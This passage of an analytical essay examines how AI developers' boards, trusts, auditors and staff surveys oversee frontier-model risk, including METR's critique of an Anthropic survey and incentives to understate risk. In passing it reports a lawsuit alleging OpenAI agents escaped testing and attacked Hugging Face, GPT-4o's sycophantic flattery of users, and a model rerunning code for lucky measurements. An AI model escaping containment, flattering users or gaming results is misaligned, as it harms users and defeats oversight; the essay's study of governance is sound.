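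The agreements do more to keep the committee informed. Its chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever the company regularly sends its directors, plus any further safety information they get. These rights wouldn't have helped with the India test, because management hadn't told the directors about it. The nonprofit's access to the company's employees may be more useful. If the two sides disagree about how much access the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could presumably use this access to interview testers without waiting for a briefing, if it knew whom to ask.

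Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nothing showed it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board tried to in 2023 by dismissing Altman, but his quick return supports Weissman's broader point. Directors may find it easier to halt one release than to dismiss a popular chief executive, but there is no public record of the committee having halted one.

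In November 2026 California sued the Foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped from their testing environment, and that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson replied that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. If the allegations are right, even completely candid managers could not have warned the committee in time, because they did not know about the attack themselves.

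Directors might also learn from the outside assessors whom OpenAI brought in that month, but the company restricts their contact with staff. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and is not on an approved list, according to an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

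### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust has clearer rules about money. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would elect their own successors. They would also elect a growing share of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

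The Trust has less control over individual decisions. It usually learns of them afterwards, so a trustee who thought a model was too dangerous would have to work through the directors the Trust elected.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees a way to get information that doesn't come from management. They can now request a public or private external review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic has committed to carry it out. They also have to approve the reviewers, so the company can't choose a sympathetic one on its own. The same update formally required regular briefings of the Trust. Management gives these briefings, but a trustee who doubts one can ask for a review.

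Anthropic also has conflict-of-interest rules for these reviewers. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. These people must also have no close personal relationship with anyone who works there, which includes sharing a home. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

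The timing limits what a review can achieve. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days. The trustees might have to wait about five weeks for a second opinion on a decision that the chief executive had already made. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require it.

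A full review is required when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. The Trust can decide on its own that the omissions are important. But the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, which is one of its most subjective judgements.

The Trust's new powers are also less secure than those of OpenAI's committee. They are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic's board can change after consulting the Trust if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it. OpenAI can end its memorandum with California only if the state agrees in writing, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it. On balance, OpenAI's committee is better placed to stop a launch, although the trustees have less reason to want one.

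### How twelve companies scored

Few developers describe their oversight in this much detail. In an assessment published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks and supported each of their 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The median score on governance, which includes board oversight and internal audit, was 20%. A company that matched the best performer on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. This gap of 55 percentage points was the largest in the study, probably because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas many methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, most companies could have promised much more by using existing practices.

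The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each and the rest scored zero. Such a score is a poor measure of independence, because Anthropic's officer both makes decisions and checks them.

The researchers graded documents rather than conduct, and they gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy they scored. A grade based on frameworks can also miss powers a company sets out elsewhere, such as the approval right in OpenAI's memorandum with California.

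### The case for internal audit

Internal audit could give directors information that has not passed through the chief executive, but most of the twelve companies scored zero on it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would propose an audit plan for the coming months, and the board would approve it. The plan could cover the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions.

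| What auditors examine | Example of a question | Cost | Disruption to launches | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour? | High | High | Fast |
| The surrounding systems | Do the access controls and monitoring work in practice? | Medium | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Do the safety committees and release approvals work as described? | Low | Low | Slowest |

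A governance audit could have caught the GPT-4 test in India by comparing a list of the tests under way with a list of the joint board's approvals. The auditor would not have needed to understand how GPT-4 worked. The same check would have shown that two of the three approvals Altman had mentioned were missing, but not whether GPT-4 was safe to test in India.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour a combination under an internal chief audit executive. Employees could handle the most sensitive material, and outside specialists could make the findings more credible.

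How often to audit depends on what the auditors are examining. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three would appear between annual audits. Annual audits may be acceptable for committee rules, which change slowly, but a year-old audit of a model's safeguards could be useless. Auditors could also make unscheduled checks or monitor some controls continuously, but this would mean more interruptions for the staff who develop and test the models.

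The auditors' access determines whether they can check candour. Policies and organisation charts show them what is meant to happen. To find out whether a summary matches what the testers believed, they need to see the raw results and interview the testers. Wider access makes a leak more likely, but a company can reduce that risk by giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long their access lasts, or having them read the most sensitive material in a controlled environment.

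Critics doubt that auditors would understand what they were reviewing, or would stay independent if they did. Gomez and colleagues note that Jonas Schuett, one of the first researchers to propose internal audit for AI developers, raised both problems in 2024. He warned that the work needs highly specialised knowledge, that it could slow down releases, and that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company run by its founders. The two problems make each other worse because the people best able to judge a dangerous-capability test have often worked with the people who designed it, or may want a job with them later.

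The objection about expertise is strong for audits of models but much weaker for audits of governance. A former bank auditor with no ties to the AI industry could compare a list of launches with a list of approvals. Capture is a danger at every level, because the company pays its auditors whether it employs them or hires a firm. The board could reduce this danger by taking charge of the chief audit executive's pay and dismissal, and by forbidding auditors to own company shares. However, shares are a large part of what attracts skilled people to many AI developers.

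## How staff judgements are collected and summarised

Records of what an AI developer's staff believe about a risk rarely become public. One partial exception is the survey of sixteen employees on which Anthropic mainly based a February 2026 finding about automated AI research. METR later obtained the questions, along with summaries of how the company had followed up on some of the answers.

### When models pass the tests

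Anthropic had relied on what it calls rule-out tests for this danger. Its engineers choose tasks that a model would probably have to manage before it could do a researcher's job. If the model fails, the company can conclude that it isn't yet dangerous in this way, but the company learns much less from a pass, because a model that can speed up a piece of code may still be very bad at deciding what to work on.

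By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, was passing most of the company's tests of research ability. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), it reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set, built partly from scaled-down versions of past research projects, it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 threshold past which Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. The designer of the tests had chosen that threshold by judgement, so the finding depended partly on opinion even before anyone surveyed the staff.

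In April, Anthropic wrote that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, beat top human performance on all the automated research tasks. It published some of the scores for comparison but did not use them in its finding. Because the tests were no longer informative, the company had to ask the people who worked with the model every day.

### Sixteen employees

In the February survey, staff judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers.

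Anthropic staff then contacted those five individually and reported that some had been forecasting an easier or different threshold and others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of the five ended up under 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

Anthropic wrote in the risk report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

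| Stage | Under 50% | Other answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As summarised in the risk report | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in the system card it published with Opus 4.6, but left them out of the risk report's entry on the survey. A director who read only the risk report would have thought that sixteen people had agreed from the start.

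METR prepared a second version of its review, assuming that Anthropic would correct the sentence about the participants. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest", which was in the survey but not in the risk report. Without that word, the employees seemed to have ruled out more than they had.

### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic had the right to veto, describes the answer options as a significant fault. An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 49%. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely", defined as under 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

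METR also doubts that employees can judge such questions accurately, however honest they are. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had worked 19% slower. Anthropic's sixteen respondents estimated their productivity gains at between 30% and 700%. Their jobs differ, but a spread that wide suggests some were measuring different things or were badly wrong.

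The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told respondents at the top that it was one of the main inputs on whether to rule in or rule out ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's scale of safety protections. The key question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, so employees knew what the company expected before they answered. METR called these faults minor and thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose.

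METR also rated the selective follow-up as minor. It thought employees might feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to expect that Anthropic had strongly pressured these five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

Anthropic had a good reason to follow up, since a question about a "drop-in replacement" is easy to misread. But contacting only the people who gave worrying answers skews the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four of the sixteen had misread the question, two imagining an easier threshold and two a harder one. The follow-up would correct the two who had overstated the danger but not the two who had understated it. Asking all sixteen to explain their answers would have avoided this.

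METR's other significant objections were to how Anthropic used the survey. METR argued that even if no model could entirely replace a researcher, models that ran all the experiments and analysed the results could greatly speed up AI progress while people still chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed, without arguing for it, that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, such as energy and weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence.

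METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The blogger thezvi had reached a similar view in February, arguing in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing protections but that its system for deciding such questions had broken down.

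### What sixteen answers can support

Suppose each of the sixteen employees privately thought the model had a 40% chance of meeting the threshold. All of them could honestly tick "unlikely", and Anthropic could accurately report that none of them thought the model was likely to meet it. But with estimates that high, the company could hardly call the risk very low. The table compares this case with two others.

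| What the sixteen believe | How many answer 50% or more | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All say 1% | 0 | 1% |
| All say 40% | 0 | 40% |
| Twelve say 5%, four say 60% | 4 | 19% |

Counting positive answers makes the group with four worried members look the most alarming, although its average estimate is less than half that of the group where everyone says 40%. It also makes the 1% and 40% groups look identical.

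The small sample is a separate problem. Suppose a fraction *p* of all technical staff think the model meets the threshold. The chance that sixteen people picked at random all think otherwise is (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. So even if Anthropic had drawn its sample at random and received sixteen clear negatives, up to about 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed (at the 95% confidence level), or 170 people in a technical staff of 1,000. The five first answers would be consistent with a wider range, from about 11% to 59% of staff.

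Anthropic chose participants deliberately rather than at random. It included staff from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance jobs because its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. This probably gave a fairer picture of ordinary work, but light users may not know how much a model can do with the best tools, and some of the sixteen participants had used versions before the final one. METR asked Anthropic to describe how much access participants had to the model and for how long.

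A larger survey is clearly feasible, since Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers for a study of how its staff use Claude. If 132 randomly chosen people had all said no, the bound would fall from 17% to about 2%. But a larger sample wouldn't fix the problem with the answer options, because 132 people who all put the probability at 40% would still tick "unlikely".

### From a survey to one officer's judgement

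Anthropic surveyed eighteen people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic published these answers without contacting the people who gave them. By then METR had sent the company a draft list of its disagreements, but it is unclear whether the list had any influence.

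The missing follow-up may be most of the reason the published April result looks more worrying than February's "none". In February, five of the sixteen people also gave an answer other than "unlikely" at first, and they were assessing a weaker model.

Anthropic added that it suspected the April numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as the February numbers had, and it judged the survey consistent with the model being below the threshold. Its suspicion may be right, but if a company discounts worrying answers in advance, its staff have little chance of changing the finding.

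That finding rested mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's qualitative judgement, drawn from talking to employees and watching them work. Anthropic conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". The officer may well have learned more this way than from eighteen survey forms, but a director can't check how many employees the officer spoke to or whether any disagreed.

Outsiders can judge specific examples better than an officer's impression, so Anthropic also described cases in which the model had failed. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, and found more after asking it to check its work. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments on a piece of code, mostly rerunning identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. But Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate weaknesses and didn't compare them with the model's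 best work.

Anthropic also started to measure whether its models were improving faster, which partly answers METR's objection about acceleration. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company divided the earlier period from the later one. Anthropic concluded, again based on its staff's judgement, that the speed-up came from causes other than AI doing the research.

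In August 2026, Anthropic published its second full risk report. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company again reported that its best task-based tests were saturated. Anthropic also saw signs of acceleration in automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Substantial numbers of engineers now thought models might fully replace junior employees within several months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

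Anthropic introduced a test, CoBench, that measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems the company's staff have already solved. An unreleased model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. CoBench should reduce the company's dependence on surveys for a while, although the 85% figure is itself a judgement. For other fields, Anthropic interviewed specialists. Its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one person, as thezvi points out.

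### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

In April 2025, OpenAI was about to update GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had run its standard tests and also A/B tests, in which a small group of users try the new version and rate it. Most of the results were favourable, but some of its staff were uneasy about the update.

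OpenAI has experienced model designers talk to each new version before launch, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Before one update, some of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy (flattering users and telling them what they want to hear), and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and it chose to release it.

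OpenAI's updated GPT-4o model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, began reversing it three days later, and later called the launch "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was putting the results of automated and A/B tests above its "vibe checks", the informal judgements of people who had tried the model.

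OpenAI had trained the update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests then measured much the same thing as the added reward, whether users liked the answers. A model that had learned to please users was likely to do well on them, so a good result was a poor reason to dismiss the testers.

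OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

These testers, unlike the sixteen people at Anthropic, didn't have to choose from a list of answers. They were candid and the decision-makers heard them, but OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh "slightly off" against a favourable number. It still hasn't explained how much unease would be enough to block a launch. One failure isn't enough to set that threshold, because testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. OpenAI could ask each tester to recommend for or against release before seeing the user ratings, and keep the answers. After a few dozen launches, it could check how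 often their unease was justified.

### Facts that only one person knows

The testers at OpenAI had noticed something odd about the update, and the people who trained it knew about the new reward. Researchers elsewhere in the company were studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, though their work was not yet part of the launch process. If these groups had shared what they knew, they might have recognised the oddity as sycophancy.

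Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a situation in which a group has enough information to make the best choice, but the information is divided so that each member alone would choose something else. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate. When each student saw only some of that candidate's good points, fewer than a quarter of the groups did, even though each group still had all the information among its members and they could talk freely.

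Four reviewers deciding on a release might all know the same three reassuring facts, while each also knows one worrying fact from their own speciality. Each would see three reasons to launch and one to wait, so all four would arrive in favour of launching, even though together they know four reasons to wait. If they started by going round the table for opinions, they might agree within minutes and never hear most of those four reasons.

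Facts that only one reviewer knows are less likely to come up in a group discussion, partly by chance. If each of four reviewers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to repeat what others have confirmed and to play down information that conflicts with their initial view.

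*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, which are tasks where a group needs to pool facts held by different members to find the right answer. Groups given these tasks were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that discussed more of their unshared facts tended to decide better.

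The figure of eight probably exaggerates the danger for a real review. Experimenters arrange the facts so that first impressions are wrong. In practice, first impressions are often right, and reviewers at an AI developer can read each other's reports. But these companies divide the work among specialists in biology, cybersecurity and model behaviour, so unshared facts are common. A survey that asks only for a conclusion has the same weakness as a quick vote. Anthropic did collect comments, but METR's description of the table suggests that the company asked employees to list what the model lacked. An employee who had seen the model do something surprisingly well had no obvious place to record that.

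### Asking for numbers before discussion

People's estimates also move towards a figure they have just seen. Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. If an obviously random number can have this effect, a senior colleague's estimate probably can too. METR worried that the label on Anthropic's table would have a similar effect, although it contained an expectation rather than a number.

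Hearing other people's answers can make a group more confident without making it more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students answer factual questions several times. When students saw others' estimates, their answers became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

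Staff can still discuss their judgements, and discussion seems to help when people commit to their own estimates first and several groups talk separately. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked thousands of people general-knowledge questions. People first answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

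*A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that combines private estimates with discussion. Experts give private estimates, see everyone's answers without names, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and then estimate again in private. The facilitator averages the final answers and doesn't push the group to agree.

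An AI developer could adapt this as follows.

1. Write a question that events can settle. For example: "If we give this model ten week-long tasks that entry-level researchers have completed, will their managers accept its work on at least eight by 1 June?"
2. Draw most of the respondents at random from the staff list, add a group of heavy users, and report the two groups separately.
3. Ask everyone for a percentage, their reasons, and any fact on either side that colleagues may not know. Do this before any meeting, and don't mention what the company expects.
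4. Circulate the answers without names. Let small groups discuss the facts first and the conclusion afterwards, led by someone who has no stake in the launch.
5. Ask everyone for a second private estimate, and keep the first. If a question needs clarifying, clarify it for everyone.
6. Send the chief executive and the board both sets of estimates, the number of people who did not answer, and the reasons given by those who were most worried.

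If the February survey had used this method, directors would have seen the five initial answers, how they changed, and the missing answer. They would also have known whether "unlikely" meant 1% or 40%. If the survey had asked a question that events could settle, Anthropic could have checked the forecasts by the summer and learned whose forecasts to rely on next time.

The staff time is manageable, since sixty people spending three hours each would use 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks for one person. If none of sixty randomly chosen respondents put the chance above 50%, the upper bound on the share of all staff who would do so is about 5%. The delay is a bigger problem, because two rounds of answers with meetings in between might take a fortnight, about an eighth of the roughly 110 days between major models. A company could run the full procedure when a model is close to a threshold,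 and a shorter written version otherwise.

Confidentiality would also be weaker. More people would have to see test results for an unreleased model, including results that could help an attacker. Removing names does little to protect staff in a small team, because a comment about a laboratory protocol may identify the one biologist who tested it. Internal audit could hold the names and edit out such clues, but it would then decide how much of each comment the decision-makers read.

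Percentages can also look more exact than they are. Nobody can score a forecast about a disaster that has never happened, so managers would have to judge people on their answers to easier questions and hope that the skill carries over. An average can also hide the view of the one person who has seen the decisive evidence. If fifty-nine employees say 1% and the only virologist says 60%, the average is about 2%. The chief executive should read the virologist's reasons before looking at the average.

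## How the cost of a finding affects the finding

A company can survey its staff carefully and still reach a distorted conclusion if one answer would have much worse consequences for the company than the other. Under the policy Anthropic followed until February 2026, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds could have forced the company to stop developing new models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of that policy, thinks this made it harder to assess the models honestly.

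### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the company's own. He described the experience in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Two thresholds worried him, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for automated AI research. People generally understood the old policy to mean that once a model crossed either threshold, Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protections in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting releases tightly enough to have a similar effect.

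Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He thought it would have done the public little good, because competitors would have carried on and Anthropic might have failed to convince anyone that its model was dangerous. He gives an example from a lower threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

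Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards would be strong enough. But he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

This is one person's account. He had been arguing for a new policy for about a year, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults, and one commenter complained that he has a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife. Still, an employee gains little by telling the public that his colleagues were under pressure to understate risks. His assurance that they resisted the pressure is weaker evidence than his report that it existed, because people who have talked themselves into a convenient conclusion usually think it is reasonable.

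He concluded that a report is easier to write honestly when its findings don't trigger an automatic penalty. Under the old policy, the writers would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards met the required standard. In a risk report, they only have to describe the current level of risk. An alarming finding can still cause problems for Anthropic, since it may attract regulators or lead to an external review, but it no longer commits the company to a pause.

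### A simple model

Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs a company *C*, and that staying silent when the model has crossed it costs the company *H*. If the company puts the probability of a crossing at *p*, the expected cost of silence is *p* × *H*. The company declares a crossing only when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. The table sets *H* at 10.

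| Cost of declaring (*C*) | Company declares when its estimate is above | What a company that believes 40% does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Declares |
| 6 | 60% | Stays silent |
| 12 | No estimate is high enough | Stays silent |

The evidence about the model is the same in every row. A reader who knows the costs can still learn something from silence, but much less when *C*, the cost of declaring, is high. If *C* is 1, silence means that the company's estimate is no higher than 10%, but if *C* is 6, the estimate could be as high as 60%.

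*H* is the company's own loss, which may be small compared with the harm to everyone else, and the company may avoid even that loss if nobody discovers the mistake. If the chance of discovery is one half, the expected loss from staying silent halves and the bars double. The 10% bar becomes 20%, and the 60% bar becomes 120%, so the company in the second row would never declare.

A company can also limit *C* by changing its rules. If a pause would cost 6 but abandoning the promise to pause would cost only 3 in lost trust, the company will abandon the promise, and the bar is 30%. Anthropic rewrote its policy before declaring that either of the two thresholds had been crossed.

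OpenAI's handling of Astra is also consistent with the model. The company declared Astra Critical only after restarting its delayed training run, when the finding would presumably have cost it less. But OpenAI had also run more tests by then, which could explain the timing just as well.

### Biased statements and biased beliefs

In the model, the company forms an honest estimate and then decides what to say. An assessor is not being candid if she believes there is a 40% chance that an AI model has crossed a threshold but writes "very unlikely" because reporting her estimate would stop a training run. Another assessor, who also dreads a pause, might persuade himself that the chance is 5%. When he writes "very unlikely", he is candidly reporting a biased belief.

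He could reach that result by checking bad news more carefully than good news. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If he reruns the test only when the result is alarming, and relies on the second result, the chance of missing the ability rises to 51% (30% plus 30% of the remaining 70%). He could honestly justify every rerun. Anthropic's selective follow-up to its February survey carried a similar risk.

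An anonymous survey could expose the first assessor but not the second, who would give the same answer in private. Karnofsky's experience may be closer to the second assessor's. When a commenter suggested that the pressure he described showed a failure of governance, he replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives. That makes deliberate misreporting less likely, but it also means protecting staff from their managers wouldn't solve the problem.

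### A frank report that stops nothing

Some critics accepted that the old policy had created this pressure but disliked Anthropic's solution. The commenter aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to misrepresent risk, the company may not be fit to govern itself. Removing the pause would remove the temptation but also leave Anthropic free to release very unsafe models.

In a two-part commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi conceded that reports which cannot block a release are more likely to be honest and complete. He objected that nothing else in the policy blocked a release either. Anthropic would have to make a strong argument for safety, but it would also judge whether that argument was strong. He also quoted Chris Painter of METR, who worried that without fixed thresholds that could halt development, danger might grow gradually and never set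 off an alarm, an effect Painter called "frog-boiling".

Critics also said that people had relied on the old commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. According to aysja, people had based career decisions on it. Better reports don't help someone who joined Anthropic because of a promise it later dropped. Habryka nevertheless thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, as long as people held the company accountable for breaking its word.

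Karnofsky replied that people everywhere feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that this doesn't show their institutions have failed. He accepted that the complaints about reliance were probably partly true, but had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. The old policy had always allowed revisions and let Anthropic lower its safeguards in some cases if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more, writing that many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound firmer than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism.

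Karnofsky cited Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards against weapons misuse to show that reports can influence decisions without an automatic penalty. Since then, when staff have considered changing a filter or exempting a customer from it, colleagues have often objected that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This effect is real, but the decisions are fairly small, and postponing a major model for six months would hurt the company far more than having to write an awkward explanation.

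Karnofsky also doubts that any leading AI company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy. If he is right, the old commitment gave the public little protection while still distorting the assessments, and Anthropic was right to drop it. But a frank report then protects people only if somebody who reads it, such as the board or a regulator, is able and willing to stop the company.

It is hard to tell whether the change has made Anthropic more candid. The company expressed more concern about automated research in its August 2026 risk report than in its February one, but its models had also become more capable.

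### Banks that report their own risk

Banks are a better test of the mechanism because regulators let large banks estimate some risks with their own models, and then base the banks' capital requirements on those estimates. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. A bank that reports a higher risk needs more capital, which is most expensive to raise when the bank is already short of it.

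Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied the trading risks of some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada. Each bank reports a figure that its trading losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred. If the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it 0.63 times on average in a quarter with 63 trading days. A bank whose losses exceed its figure much more often than that has probably reported too little risk.

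The researchers collected 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. Banks averaged 0.54 excess losses per quarter over the whole period, close to what accurate reporting would produce, but the rate varied widely. It averaged only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, then 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

Markets were unusually volatile in those years, so the researchers compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), it had 1.17 more excess losses in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the sample average. The effect was stronger when trading made up more of the bank's business, after its shares did badly, and when the financial system was under stress.

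Banks that lose capital may just have worse models. To test this, Begley and colleagues used a rule that punishes inaccurate reports. Banks with up to four excess losses in a year are in a green zone, and those with five to nine are in a yellow zone, with more scrutiny and higher capital requirements. A bank just inside the yellow zone already faces many of the penalties for entering it, so it has less to lose from another excess loss. Such banks had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. A bank with five recent excess losses may well have a somewhat worse model than a bank with four, but model quality seems unlikely to drop sharply at exactly that line.

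*Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoids the problem in another way, by comparing different banks' risk estimates for the same loans, which the banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk.

Ordinary lending shows a similar pattern. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual loans in Germany, where regulators had begun to let banks use their own risk models. The new system was phased in, so the researchers could compare loans under the new and old rules. Banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. An early version of the paper put actual default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points above the banks' estimates. If a bank predicted that 1% of borrowers would default, for example, the true figure might be 1.5% to 2%.

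Loans made under the new system defaulted more often, although the banks' models gave them lower risk ratings for regulatory purposes. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the people who set the prices knew the loans were riskier than the regulator had been told. If so, the bias was more in what the banks reported than in what they believed.

### How far the comparison goes

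Together, these studies are good evidence that institutions report less risk when reporting it is expensive. They provide little evidence about how large the effect is at an AI developer. A bank can check its risk estimates against new trading results every day, while a developer may never learn whether its estimate of a catastrophe was right. This makes understatement harder to detect at a developer, and so probably more tempting.

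A bank that slightly lowers its risk estimate can hold slightly less capital, but an AI developer's finding that a model is below a threshold may save an entire product. On the other hand, a developer that declares a model dangerously capable also advertises how capable it is, whereas a bank doesn't attract customers by announcing that its trading is dangerous. Many of the staff who assess AI models chose the work because they fear the technology, and they may resist pressure that a bank's risk modellers would not.

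### Making an honest finding cheaper

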